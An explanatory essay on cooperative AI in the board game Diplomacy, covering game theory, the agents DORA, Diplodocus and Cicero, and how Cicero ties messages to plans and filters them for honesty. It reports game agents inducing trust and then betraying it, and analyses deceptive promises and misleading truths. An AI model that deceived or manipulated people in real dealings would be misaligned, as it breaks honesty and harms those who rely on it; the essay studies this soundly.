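# Cooperative AI in mixed-motive games: can agents that negotiate with humans be both effective and trustworthy?

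## Games in which interests partly conflict, and how Diplomacy works

Cooperative AI is the study of how agents, programs that choose actions in pursuit of an objective, can cooperate with people or other machines. Cooperation is harder when their interests partly conflict, as when a program negotiates a price for its owner or needs allies in a board game only one player can win. Such an agent may do well for itself, but that doesn't mean people should believe what it tells them. Much of the evidence on whether they should comes from a single board game, Diplomacy.

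### Common interest, conflict and the ground between

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each participant's result depends on what the others do too. A participant's payoff is the value of their result, written as a number. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) sorts games by how closely the players' payoffs rise and fall together. In a game of pure common interest, whatever helps one player helps the rest, as when two people carrying a heavy box into the lounge both want it to get there. Chess is a game of pure conflict, in which one side's gain is always the other side's loss. Such games are usually called zero-sum, because gains and losses cancel out.

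Everything in between is a mixed-motive game, in which the players' interests partly coincide and partly conflict. In traffic, for example, a driver who wants to cross several busy lanes needs someone to make room. The driver behind may be willing, but only if the first car won't stay in her lane. Both want to avoid a collision, but each would rather the other waited.

Mixed motives are far more common than pure conflict. In the simplest games, with two players and two choices each, there are 144 distinct ways to rank the outcomes, and Dafoe and colleagues point out that the overwhelming majority involve some common interest. Pure conflict is even rarer with three players, because two of them can usually gain by combining against the third.

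This holds even when the game as a whole is zero-sum. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020) formalizes the idea with games in which all the players' payoffs add up to zero after every combination of moves, but an alliance of some players can still make all its members better off. For example, if A and B cooperate and gain 1 each while C loses 2, the total is still zero. The paper also identifies games in which two players face a dilemma about whether to cooperate with each other once the third follows a fixed policy (a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation). Diplomacy repeatedly puts its players in a very similar position.

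### The rules of Diplomacy

Allan Calhamer designed Diplomacy for seven players. Under the official rulebook, Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008), each player controls one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War: Austria-Hungary, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The players draw their powers at random, and after that the game involves no luck.

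The map has 34 supply centres, marked territories that each let their owner keep one army or fleet. Russia starts with four and the other powers with three each, which leaves twelve unowned. A power that controls 18, a majority, wins. The players can also agree to end the game earlier in a draw, shared equally by everyone who still has a piece on the board.

Each turn represents half a year and begins with negotiation, which lasts thirty minutes on the first turn and fifteen on each later one. Players talk in twos and threes, often in another room. They may say anything, and no agreement is binding, even a written one. Each player then secretly writes an order for each of their units, and all players reveal their orders at the same time. A player who relied on a promise therefore learns whether it was kept only when it is too late to respond that turn. Players call this version full-press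 Diplomacy. In the no-press version, they submit orders without exchanging messages.

Negotiation matters in Diplomacy because of one kind of order, called support. All units are equally strong and a province can hold only one, so an unsupported army's attack on another unsupported army fails. A second unit can give up its own move to add its strength to the attack. In the rulebook's basic example, a French army in Marseilles moves on Burgundy, which a German army occupies, with support from another French army in Gascony. The French have two units against one, so the German army has to leave.

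The supporting unit may belong to a different player, as the rulebook's sample game shows. In the spring of 1902, Turkey attacks a Russian fleet in Rumania with a strength of two, but the fleet defends with a strength of three and the attack fails. In the autumn, one Austrian army supports the Turkish attack, and another attacks a Russian army that is supporting the fleet, cancelling that army's support. Turkey cancels the remaining Russian support itself, and the attack succeeds. Without Austria's help, it would have been two against two and failed again.

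Each power starts with three or four units, too few to do much to another power without help. According to Renegade Game Studios' *Diplomacy Quick Start Rules* (2023), no player starts with the ability to eliminate another. The powers also begin roughly level, as Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues observe in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), so a player who wants to get ahead has to find allies. Players also need to talk because orders are secret. Two players who want to move together cannot watch each other and adjust, so they have to agree on a plan beforehand.

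The powers compete because the map has a fixed number of centres. In the sample game, they have taken all the neutral centres by the end of the second year, and from then on a power can gain a centre only if another loses one. Two players also cannot both reach the 18 centres needed to win, because there are only 34. If two loyal allies conquered the whole board and split it evenly, each would hold 17 and neither would win. They could agree on a draw, but a player who wants to win has to turn on the ally at some point, and both know this from the start. Wizards of the Coast tells players that they need help to survive but must eventually stand alone to win.

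So for much of the game, two neighbours may have more to gain from working together than from fighting, even though only one player can win. Lying is an accepted part of play. In a rulebook example of how units block each other, the Russian player tells Germany that he will move out of Prussia, then stays put, and two German units that needed the space fail to move. Renegade Game Studios cautions, however, that players who consistently lie end up without willing allies.

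### A promise between neighbours

An example with invented payoffs shows the problem. Austria and Italy share a border, and they promise to support each other's attacks this turn. If both keep the promise, each gets 3. If one keeps it and the other attacks its partner, the attacker gets 5 and the loyal partner gets 0. If both break it, each gets 1. Austria's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Italy keeps its promise | Italy breaks its promise |
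|---|---|---|
| **Austria keeps its promise** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Austria breaks its promise** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose there is only one turn and Austria cares only about its own payoff. If Italy keeps its word, Austria gets 3 by keeping its own word and 5 by breaking it. If Italy breaks its word, Austria gets 0 by keeping its own and 1 by breaking it, so Austria does better by breaking its word whatever Italy does. Italy faces the same payoffs and reaches the same conclusion, so both break their promises and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by keeping them. Game theorists call this the Prisoner's Dilemma.

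It might seem that Austria's trouble is uncertainty about Italy, and that a bit more confidence would fix it. The opposite is true. Let *p* be the probability, in Austria's estimate, that Italy keeps its promise. Then Austria can expect

- from keeping: 3*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 3*p*
- from breaking: 5*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 4*p*

The advantage of breaking is the difference, 1 + *p*. It is positive for every value of *p* and grows with *p*, so the more Austria trusts Italy, the more Austria stands to gain by betraying it.

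Austria and Italy can talk before they submit their orders, but Diplomacy allows only what economists call cheap talk. *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) defines this as communication that is costless, nonbinding and unverifiable. A Diplomacy promise fits the definition during the talks, although everyone can check it a few minutes later when the orders are revealed. Cheap talk doesn't change the payoffs in the table. Austria does better if Italy keeps its promise, whether Austria itself is loyal (3 instead of 0) or not (5 instead of 1). An honest Austria and a treacherous Austria therefore have the same reason to say "I will support you", so Italy learns nothing from hearing it.

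The problem here is the payoffs, not talk itself. If the 5 were a 2, betraying a loyal partner would yield less than standing by them. Then, if Austria expected Italy to keep its word, Austria's best move would be to keep its word too. A player who expected betrayal would still do better to betray (1 instead of 0), but a promise could remove that expectation. Dafoe and colleagues call such an announcement self-committing: once the partner believes it, the speaker has an incentive to carry it out.

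How much talk can achieve thus depends on how far the players' interests overlap. In a zero-sum game, costless messages carry no information in any equilibrium (a state in which no player gains by changing strategy alone), as Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course. They can carry some when the players' preferences partly align, but there is always another equilibrium in which messages are meaningless and ignored. Farrell studied firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one of them, and found that talk helped them coordinate only partly if their interests conflicted even slightly. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) reject two sweeping views they found among economists, that talk generally leads to good outcomes and that nobody should ever believe it.

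A binding promise by Austria to support Italy if and only if Italy supports Austria would solve the one-turn problem. Diplomacy has no way to make promises binding, but a betrayed neighbour can hit back in later turns, so a player considering betrayal has to take retaliation into account.

### Why researchers chose this game

For decades, game-playing programs won their famous victories in games of pure conflict, such as chess, Go and two-player poker. These games are mathematically convenient, but communication has no value in them, as Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues note in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022). Diplomacy players, by contrast, must build trust in a setting that encourages them to trust nobody.

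Diplomacy also makes it easier to check whether people keep their word. It is normally very hard to tell whether a speaker meant what they said. Diplomacy players can say anything, but much of their conversation is about a small set of provinces and units, and their orders are recorded. Wongkamjan and colleagues use this to compare what a player said with what the player then did. If Germany agrees to move to Sweden and attacks Norway instead, we can see from the orders that it broke a commitment, although it is harder to tell whether it lied.

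Agents that play the full game with people draw on two techniques, language models and reinforcement learning. A language model learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next, which allows it to write text of its own. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to favour the actions that have earned it reward. Bakhtin, Brown and their colleagues at Meta combined the two in an agent named Cicero, which in 2022 placed in the top tenth of the regular players in an online league. Later researchers have used Cicero both as an opponent for people and as an adviser to them. In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) used it to advise novices who barely knew the rules.

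By then the wider research programme was called cooperative AI. Dafoe and colleagues, most of them at the company DeepMind, wrote their paper for a workshop on the subject at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in December 2020. They counted citations and found that around 10 to 15% of machine-learning papers' references on multi-agent topics were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics. They wanted the field to turn towards games that leave room for cooperation. They defined cooperative AI as research that helps people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare, and said it would have to supply understanding of others, communication, commitment, and institutions such as norms and laws. They warned against stretching the term to cover related ideas such as "trustworthy AI". They also warned that skill at cooperating can be used to exclude others, or can become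 coercive. In May 2021 Dafoe and five co-authors made the case to a general scientific audience in a comment in *Nature*, "Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground". They argued that cooperative intelligence was unlikely to appear as a by-product of other AI research, according to the University of Waterloo's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021).

### Effective, trustworthy, trusted

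Calling an agent a good negotiator can mean that it is effective, trustworthy or trusted. An agent is effective if it achieves its own objective when its partners and rivals are people. It is trustworthy if others can rely on what it says and promises, even when breaking its word would benefit it. It is trusted if people do rely on it. The entry on trust in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar distinction between trust, which is an attitude people have, and trustworthiness, which is a property of the one they trust, though ideally the two go together.

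An agent's effectiveness, its trustworthiness and whether others trust it need not go together. In the table above, a loyal Austria gets 0 if its partner doubts its loyalty and attacks first, while a treacherous Austria gets 5 if its partner believes it. An agent could be effective without being trustworthy or trusted if its tactics were strong enough to gain ground while its neighbours rightly disbelieved everything it said. It could be trustworthy but neither trusted nor effective if it kept every promise, but no one believed it and it lost. It could also be trusted but neither trustworthy nor effective if it charmed everyone into relying on it, then let them down at such bad moments that it lost anyway.

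Of the three, trustworthiness is the hardest to observe. Researchers can count supply centres and ask players whom they believed. But if the 5 in the table were a 2, a wholly selfish Austria that expected Italy to keep its promise would keep its own too, and an onlooker could not tell it apart from an honest one. The two behave differently only on turns when Austria would gain from betrayal. An honest agent gives up that gain, so it is an open question whether an agent that plays to win among people can be both effective and trustworthy, and whether people would trust it if it were.

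## Effectiveness: playing well with people rather than with copies of oneself

The usual way to make a program strong at a game is self-play, in which it plays against copies of itself and training reinforces the moves that win. Programs trained largely this way have beaten the best people at chess, Go and poker. But an agent is effective in Diplomacy only if it does well when the other players are people, and self-play alone gives it no practice with them.

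### Why self-play works for chess and not for alliances

In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent doesn't need to play differently against people than against copies of itself. With enough computing power, suitable self-play algorithms approach an equilibrium. Because one side's gain is the other's loss, an opponent can't gain by departing from that equilibrium, so the agent can ignore who its opponent is and how they think. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that in a balanced game such an agent won't lose on average to anyone.

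This guarantee no longer holds when players can form alliances. Suppose Austria and Italy each have an army beside a province that a single Turkish army holds. To capture it, one must attack and the other must support the attack, and a support order counts only if it names the partner's exact move. Either country can attack with the other's support. Each plan is an equilibrium, because once both players expect it, neither gains by doing anything else. If both attack, or both support, the Turkish army stays where it is.

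Copies of one program will settle on one of these plans more or less by accident, and it will then work every time they play each other. If people have the opposite habit, the program will fail with them every time, even though it plays just as it did in training. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2021) uses much the same example. More computing power does not fix this, because nothing in the program's experience favours the human habit. Language is the extreme case, because programs that develop a way of talking to each other from scratch will almost certainly not arrive at English.

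### DORA, an agent that had never seen a human game

The same researchers tested this with DORA, an agent that learned no-press Diplomacy purely by self-play. They began with a popular two-player version, France against Austria, which has the same map and rules but no one to ally with. DORA played 26 games against top players of this version, who could practise against it beforehand as often as they liked. It won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73% as France, the harder side. Its overall score was 87%, or 78% after a statistical correction for chance. DORA beat people comfortably, but even in this two-player version self-play had fallen well short of the theoretical ideal. The best program the team trained solely to exploit DORA won 86% of its games against it.

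Most games with all seven players end without an outright winner, so the researchers divided the points in proportion to the square of each player's number of supply centres. If three survivors hold 16, 10 and 8 centres, the squares are 256, 100 and 64, and the scores are 61%, 24% and 15%. Seven equally good players would each average one seventh of the points, or 14.3%.

Bakhtin and colleagues put one copy of an agent in a game with six copies of another. SearchBot, in the table below, is an earlier agent that learned from human games.

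| One copy of | Among six copies of | Average score of the one |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA, second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second training run | DORA | 3.2% |

Six DORAs work together very well, but in a way that excludes outsiders, and a lone SearchBot among them was nearly wiped out. It should have done well if DORA were simply a mediocre player, as the first row alone might suggest. The last two rows are more telling, because the second DORA differed from the first only in the random numbers used in its training. Each run had apparently developed its own conventions, which were as foreign to the other run as to SearchBot.

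The team also trained an agent by a similar method, but started from networks already trained on human games. Playing alone against six SearchBots, it scored 36.3%, more than three times DORA's result, but against six DORAs it scored only 3.2%. Which agents it could play well with depended on the networks it started from. To get the best version, the researchers had to freeze the part that proposed moves and stop training early.

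### Staying close to human play

Self-play can drift away from how people play. An alternative is to train a program on records of human games to predict what a person would do in a given position, and then have it do that. Such programs tend to play worse than the people they imitate, in chess and Go as well as Diplomacy.

Imitation models also confuse cause and effect. In one position from Bakhtin and colleagues' work on Cicero, their imitation model gave a 94% probability that England would ship an army to Norway. Then Russia sent England a message thanking it for agreeing to ship the army to Belgium instead. England had not agreed to this, but the model now gave Belgium an 85% probability. In human games, people usually send such thanks after a real agreement, so the model had learned that the thanks predict the move. A player who noticed this could have influenced the model's moves by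 thanking it for agreements it had never made.

The Meta researchers' solution, an algorithm named piKL, combines imitation with the pursuit of reward. It assumes that each player *i* wants a policy π that scores well but doesn't stray too far from an anchor policy τ, the one learned by imitating people. In symbols, the player maximizes

U(π) = u(π) − λ · D(π ‖ τ)

Here u(π) is the expected value of the policy π, given what the other players do. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(a)/τ(a)) over the actions *a* that π picks. It is zero if π and τ are identical, and grows as π puts more weight on actions that people rarely choose. The number λ (lambda) sets how strongly the player is penalized for departing from human play. At a very high λ the player does what people do, and at λ = 0 it considers only its expected score.

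A short calculation gives the best policy. Write Q(a) for the expected value of action *a*. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another can't improve U, which means that Q(a) − λ log(π(a)/τ(a)) has to be the same for every action. Rearranged, this says that

π(a) is proportional to τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)

So each action starts with its human probability, and the formula then multiplies it by a factor that grows with its value.

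To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a player has agreed not to attack a neighbour. People in this position keep the agreement 70% of the time and attack the other 30%. Keeping it leads to an expected final score of 0.10, and attacking leads to 0.16.

- With λ = 0.1, keeping gets a weight of 0.7 × e^1 = 1.90 and attacking 0.3 × e^1.6 = 1.49. The player keeps the agreement with probability 1.90/3.39, or about 56%.
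- With λ = 0.01, keeping gets 0.7 × e^10, about 15,400, and attacking 0.3 × e^16, about 2.7 million. The probability of keeping falls to about 0.6%.

In both cases, the player has the same habits and could gain the same six points by breaking them. The only difference is λ, which sets how readily the player gives up its habits for those points. Attacking becomes the more likely move when λ falls below about 0.07.

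In a real game Q isn't fixed, because the value of an attack depends on what the other players do, and their choices depend on their own predictions. piKL therefore computes policies over repeated rounds. In round *t* it uses the formula above to compute a new policy for each player from the others' current average policies, then mixes it into that player's own average with weight 1/*t*. The averages converge to an equilibrium of a modified game in which each player is penalized for deviating from human play. Policies suited to a game among six copies of DORA mostly drop out because their penalties are too large.

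### Diplodocus among people

The 2022 no-press agent, Diplodocus, uses a variant with many values of λ. It treats the other players as a mixture of types, from those who nearly always follow human habit to those who go after every advantage, and draws a type at random for each player in every round of the calculation. It chooses its own moves with a very low λ (0.0001 on every turn after the first), so it plays close to the best reply to opponents it models as fairly human. The researchers also used this calculation during self-play, with the anchor policy fixed, so that the agent could practise against copies of itself without drifting away from human play.

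They then ran a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one of four agents, and each agent played 50 games. The players knew that one of the seven was a program but not which. The organisers paid them by the hour and not by results, to discourage collusion.

| Agent | How it learned | Average score among people |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | self-play anchored to human play | 27% ± 4 |
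| Diplodocus-Low | the same, with a looser anchor in training | 26% ± 4 |
| BRBot | best reply to an imitation of people | 23% ± 4 |
| DORA | self-play alone | 13% ± 3 |

DORA, which had decisively beaten top players one against one, came 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games. Its score of 13% was about average, so its strength in the two-player game gave it no visible advantage once it needed allies. The two versions of Diplodocus came first and third in a rating that also accounts for the strength of the opposition and the power each player drew.

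The margins in the table are one standard error, and Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the tournament doesn't prove Diplodocus is better than the best people, or even clearly better than BRBot. In a second test, each agent played against a varied population of programs, and the gap was wider. The two versions of Diplodocus scored 29% and 28%, and BRBot scored 18%. The researchers suggest that BRBot had learned to exploit blunders that an imitation model makes more often than real people do.

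Three expert players also reviewed games without knowing which agent was which. All three found DORA weak, and one remarked that it didn't seem to account for vindictiveness, as when it played Turkey and kept moving as though Russia would not attack. All three named a Diplodocus agent as the strongest and as the one they would most like to work with, but they disagreed sharply about the individual versions. Two thought Diplodocus-Low superb, while the third called it "very weak". One said Diplodocus-High had a low ability to cooperate, while another, who had seen different games, found that ability very strong. One expert wanted Diplodocus-Low as an ally partly because its changes of alliance looked predictable enough to exploit.

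*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of stories about AI systems that surprised researchers, includes Markus Zijlstra's account of playing against Diplodocus. Zijlstra is an expert player who helped to develop Cicero. In one game he played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. Early on, Diplodocus moved into one of Austria's home centres, the supply centres a power starts with, which players of the no-press game often take for an act of war. It then built two fleets and repeatedly gave Zijlstra's units support that they didn't need tactically. He read this as an offer to work together, accepted it, and left himself a little open. Diplodocus immediately launched an attack that crippled him.

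This is one game, remembered by one of the people involved, but it shows an advantage of staying close to human play. Zijlstra could read the useless supports as friendly because people make such gestures. An agent with its own conventions, like DORA, might have been unable to give that impression. Players cannot talk in this version of the game, so Diplodocus had made no promise, but it still led an expert to rely on it and attacked him as soon as he did.

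Diplodocus also used strategies it hadn't copied from people. As Germany, traditionally a land power, it often built mainly fleets early in the game and attacked Scandinavia, leaving its border with France weak. Zijlstra says that most French players didn't attack, because a Germany full of fleets didn't look like a threat to them. In another game, it abandoned the whole of England, recaptured it later and finished in a very strong position. Zijlstra has since adopted a milder form of its strategy, but still finds the full version too risky because it depends entirely on how one neighbour behaves.

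### How Cicero plans a turn

Cicero faces the same problem, but it also has to talk with the other players. Its anchor policy comes from a model trained on human games from webDiplomacy, which takes both the messages and the board as input. The dataset contained 125,261 games, 40,408 of them with dialogue, for a total of nearly 13 million messages. For each player, Cicero starts with the 35 most plausible sets of orders, drawn from both the imitation model and a policy learned through self-play.

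Next Cicero predicts what each of the other six players will do. Conversations are private, so it runs piKL separately on each pair made up of itself and one other player, using only the conversation those two have had. If Cicero, as Italy, has discussed a move to Venice with Austria, France doesn't know about it and shouldn't react to it in the calculation. Cicero also has to allow for agreements it can't see. Germany may have promised to support France into either the Ruhr or Munich, and whichever it is, their orders will match. Cicero therefore draws 1,000 combinations of orders from its separate predictions and gives more weight to those that fit together the way human players' orders do.

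Like Diplodocus, Cicero uses a range of player types in these predictions, with six values of λ from 0.001 to 0.3. In the invented example above, a player with the lowest value almost never keeps the agreement, and one with the highest keeps it 66% of the time. The average over all six is about 24%, if we hold the values of the two actions fixed and ignore Cicero's further adjustment for uncertain positions. This forecast is cautious, since 70% of people would have kept the agreement.

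Cicero uses a value function to judge where a set of orders leads. The function estimates each player's final score from a given position. The team trained it by self-play anchored to human play. Its inputs include the board and the recent orders but none of the messages.

Finally, Cicero picks its own orders. It doesn't draw them at random from a piKL policy, but takes the single action with the highest total of

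expected value + 0.003 × log τ(a)

and this total says a lot about how far human habit holds Cicero back. In the example, the bonus for the more human choice is 0.003 × log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.0025. Attacking is worth 0.06 more than keeping the agreement, so Cicero attacks. It would do the same for any gain above a quarter of a percentage point of score. Even if 99% of people in its position kept their word, a gain of 1.4 points would be enough. Bakhtin and colleagues say that the term makes Cicero prefer consistency with its conversations when several actions have similar values, and it can hardly do more than that.

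An agent like this keeps an agreement if keeping it looks like the best move. It may often be, since a betrayed neighbour can retaliate on the board and the value function can partly account for that. But the function doesn't take promises as input, so it can't distinguish a broken promise from an attack that nobody had ruled out. Cicero also considers its dialogue only in terms of the current turn's orders. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't model how its messages will affect a relationship over the rest of the game.

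Cicero replans whenever it sends or receives a message, and its latest plan guides what it writes. In one position Cicero, as France, was stuck in a fight with England and proposed calling it off. The researchers tried three replies. When England agreed, Cicero put the chance of an English retreat at 85% and pulled its own fleet back. When England answered that it couldn't trust Cicero, Cicero predicted an attack and kept fighting. When England agreed on condition that France also pull its armies out of Kiel and Holland, Cicero moved its fleet away but kept the armies on the coast, because vacating both places would have made it too vulnerable. So Cicero responds to what people say without simply believing them, which the imitation model failed to do when Russia thanked it for Belgium.

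### Forty anonymous games

Simulated games suggested that Cicero's planning helped. Playing alone against six agents that only imitated people, Cicero scored 32.0%, and this fell to about 26% when the researchers gave it a value function learned from human games without self-play. But the simulations also showed that such tests reveal little about negotiation. Settings that made Cicero send about four times as many messages raised its score against the imitators to 50.4%. In human games, frequent friendly messages usually go with friendly behaviour, so the imitators behaved well towards anyone who wrote to them a lot. Against six copies of Cicero, the extra messages made almost no difference, so the team had to test Cicero with people to find out how it would do with them.

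Cicero played 40 games in a "blitz" league on webDiplomacy between 19 August and 13 October 2022, with five minutes of negotiation per turn. Each game stopped at the end of game year 1908 if nobody had won by then, and took at most two hours. Players couldn't see each other's usernames, and nobody told them that one of the seven players was a machine. Cicero played against 82 different people and sent 5,277 messages, about 130 per game.

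Cicero's mean score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for the people it played. Bakhtin and colleagues correctly describe this as more than double, but the comparison slightly exaggerates Cicero's advantage. The scores in a game add up to 100%, so the six people had to share what Cicero left them, and (100 − 25.8)/6 is 12.4. The 14.3% that an average player would get is a better baseline, and Cicero scored 1.8 times as much.

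Cicero's ranking in the top 10% leaves out the 37 of its 82 opponents who played only once. Among the remaining players, it ranked fourth of 46 in the score table in the supplementary materials. Among the 19 who played five games or more, it was second, behind a person who averaged 35% over 11 games. Cicero also won an eight-game tournament within the league. The exact ranks are uncertain because luck counts for a lot in a handful of games. Diplodocus's average over 50 games had a standard error of four points, and Cicero's over 40 is unlikely to be much more precise. There is little doubt that Cicero was better than the average player in this league, but little can be said about how it compares with the best.

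The result is still strong because it comes from real opponents who had no reason to go easy on Cicero. Against them, DORA's problem of using conventions that nobody else shares would have shown up at once. There is also some evidence that negotiation helped. Cicero took part in 2.6 moves per game in which one player supported another's attack and the attack took place as planned. The figure would have been 2.1 if it had submitted the orders it had planned before anyone spoke. Its human opponents coordinated better, at 3.5 per game, so some of Cicero's advantage over them probably came from tactics rather than skill with allies.

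The five-minute turns may also have helped Cicero. A person has to hold up to six conversations one message at a time, while Cicero handled each one on a separate machine. It sometimes contradicted its own plans or sent messages that didn't match the board, and the researchers suspect that people overlooked this partly because they were in a hurry. The researchers expect formats with longer negotiations to be harder, since players there make more detailed and complex plans.

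The team hid which player was Cicero because, in earlier no-press games, some players said they had tried to identify the agent so that they could attack it, and the team wanted to see how Cicero would do without that handicap. Cicero therefore scored 25.8% with players who took it for a person, and its score could be quite different with players who knew it was a machine. Hidden usernames also kept players it had betrayed from recognising it in the next game. And because everyone knew when a game would end, nobody could punish a betrayal on the last turn.

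Above all, the score counts supply centres regardless of how a player got them. A power that reaches twelve centres while cooperating with a loyal ally gets the same credit as one that reaches twelve by taking six from its ally.

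## Honesty: when a planning agent's message is sincere, and whether Cicero's were

A Diplomacy player who takes six centres from an ally may have lied all game, or may have meant every promise and changed their mind at the last minute. People who disagree about whether Cicero was honest often mean different things by "honest", so it helps to separate those meanings before looking at how Cicero worked.

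### Five ways to end up attacking Venice

Suppose Austria has an army in Trieste, next to Venice, which belongs to Italy. At the end of the turn Austria attacks Venice. Any of the following could have happened during the negotiation.

| | What Austria tells Italy | What Austria is planning at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| **False statement** | "Turkey told me it's about to attack you." Turkey told Austria nothing of the sort. | To attack Venice while Italy looks the other way |
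| **Insincere promise** | "My army will stay in Trieste." | To attack Venice |
| **Sincere promise, later broken** | "My army will stay in Trieste." | To stay in Trieste. Germany then offers to support an attack on Venice, and Austria changes its orders. |
| **True but misleading message** | "I'm sending my armies in Vienna and Budapest east." | To do exactly that, and to attack Venice from Trieste |
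| **Silence** | Nothing | To attack Venice |

The claim about Turkey is false whatever Austria does next. A promise is harder to judge because it concerns a future action. It is sincere if, at the moment of sending it, the sender plans to keep it.

If Austria promises in Diplomacy not to attack Venice and then attacks it, Italy can't tell whether the promise was insincere or Austria changed its mind later. The message and the orders are the same in both cases. The only difference is what Austria planned when it wrote the message, which a human player never has to reveal. A program's plan is data, so its developers can store it with each message and compare the two.

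The message about Vienna and Budapest is true, and silence can't be false, but either can leave Italy believing that Venice is safe. If Austria uses either for that purpose, it is deceiving Italy, since deception means causing or trying to cause a false belief in order to gain from it. Even a sincere promise can turn into deception if Austria changes its mind with three minutes left and doesn't tell Italy, because Austria is then profiting from a belief it knows to be false.

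### Teaching a model which words go with which plans

Cicero's dialogue model learned to write by imitating messages from human games. People lie in those games, so imitation alone would have taught it to lie too. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore gave the model a plan along with the position and the conversation, so that it would learn which words go with which plans. This plan, which they called the message's intent, consists of the actions that the sender and recipient will most likely take, on this turn and the next few, if neither writes anything more. MetaAI_Official, the team's Reddit account, described this control over the dialogue as critical to the research.

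Records of human games contain messages and orders but no intents, so the researchers had to infer the intents. They did not use the orders each player finally submitted, because those can contradict the player's messages. Suppose a human playing England wrote "I won't touch Belgium" and then attacked it. A model trained with the submitted orders as labels would learn that people who plan to attack Belgium deny it. A player who changed their mind after writing would cause the same problem.

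Instead, the team trained a second model to read a conversation and predict the orders, and used its predictions as the labels. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team removed likely lies from this model's training data. For every turn, they estimated the probability that a player would open the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". They discarded the 5% of turns with the highest probabilities and called the rest the "truthful" subset.

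To label a message, they showed the model the conversation only up to that point, followed by two invented messages in which the players tell each other they have entered those orders. The model therefore predicted what the players would do if they had just reached a firm agreement.

The researchers checked the labels against 194 hand-labelled messages. For "Can you move Munich to Burgundy?", for example, the right label includes an order for the army in Munich to move to Burgundy. A basic version of the model got 77% right. Accuracy rose to 87% when they started from a model already trained on Diplomacy dialogue, to 93% when they added the invented agreement, and to 97% when they used the lie detector to remove likely lies. That last step added four points, or about eight messages. The 97% measures how well the labels match the words of human messages, not how honest Cicero was.

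Cicero learned to talk from players who lied as well as from truthful ones. The labelling model was trained on the cleaned data, then labelled every message in the dialogue data, including the lies. England's false promise "I won't touch Belgium" would be labelled with a plan that leaves Belgium alone, so even a lie could serve as an example of how a sincere player talks. This is a neat solution for promises about orders, but it does much less about misleading truths, because these seldom provoke an accusation of lying and their labels don't show what the sender left out.

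### From a plan to a message

During a game, the planner supplies the intent. For the current turn, Cicero's half of the intent is the single set of orders it would submit if the turn ended now. Bakhtin and colleagues say that this choice maximizes Cicero's honesty and its ability to coordinate, but risks revealing its plans to people who could exploit them.

Cicero chooses the recipient's half differently. It first narrows the recipient's possible orders to those at least a tenth as probable as the most likely one, so its suggestions are ones the other player might well agree to. From these it picks the orders that are best for Cicero.

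In an exchange that Meta published, Cicero, playing Austria, advises Italy to move an army from Venice to Piedmont, where it can help hold off France. Meta notes that the move also makes Austria safer, because an army in Venice could enter Trieste directly. The advice may have been good for both countries, and it contains nothing false, but Cicero didn't mention Trieste.

Two expert players who also co-wrote the paper rated unfiltered messages in 126 positions without knowing which version of the model had written them. They judged 93% of the full model's messages consistent with its plan, compared with 83% for a version given the position but no intent. The intents improved consistency, but nine of the full model's 126 messages still didn't fit its plan.

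### What the filters remove

Cicero runs each draft message through a series of filters. Most check for nonsense, rudeness or repetition, but two matter for honesty.

The correspondence filter checks whether a message fits Cicero's planned orders. It uses a model that predicts orders from conversations to compute how probable those orders are with and without the message. If the message makes them less probable by more than a set threshold, Cicero discards it. For example, if Cicero plans to attack Venice, "my army will stay in Trieste" should make the attack look less likely, so the filter should reject the message.

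The researchers calibrated this filter on 1,013 messages from five games that an early version of Cicero had played with people. Annotators had found 20 messages that contradicted the intent. The filter caught 13 of these (65%) and also removed 24% of the others, which would leave seven contradictions among roughly 760 messages, just under 1%. At the same rate, about 50 of the 5,277 messages Cicero sent in the league would have contradicted its plans, a little more than one per game. This is a rough guess, because 20 examples are very few and the team set the threshold on the same messages.

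The filter may also be weakest against surprise attacks, where it matters most. Its threshold was a drop of 0.005, apparently in plain probability. If so, the filter can't be triggered when Cicero plans an attack that the model already gives a probability below 0.005, because the probability can't fall by that much.

Screenshot Media's *Meta's new AI can deceive and beat humans* reported that early versions of Cicero were outright deceptive and that the researchers added filters to make it lie less. The supplement, however, describes an expert player's review of the messages that the correspondence filter blocked in five games of self-play. Most were bad or vague. The expert found no contradiction that would have helped Cicero if sent, and the errors looked more like a language model's mistakes than a strategy.

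The value filter instead removes messages that are likely to hurt Cicero's own results. Brown and colleagues compare the problem to rock-paper-scissors, where a player who honestly announces "rock" will lose. Cicero drafts eight messages, predicts how the recipient would act after reading each one, and computes how well its planned orders would do against that response. The calculation assumes that the recipient knows the message but not Cicero's orders. If the best and worst drafts differ by at least 0.007 in expected score, or by a factor of 1.1, Cicero drops the worst three and picks at random from the other five. The team set these limits so that the filter would act about 15% of the time. When experts compared kept and dropped messages and had a preference, they chose the kept one 62% of the time.

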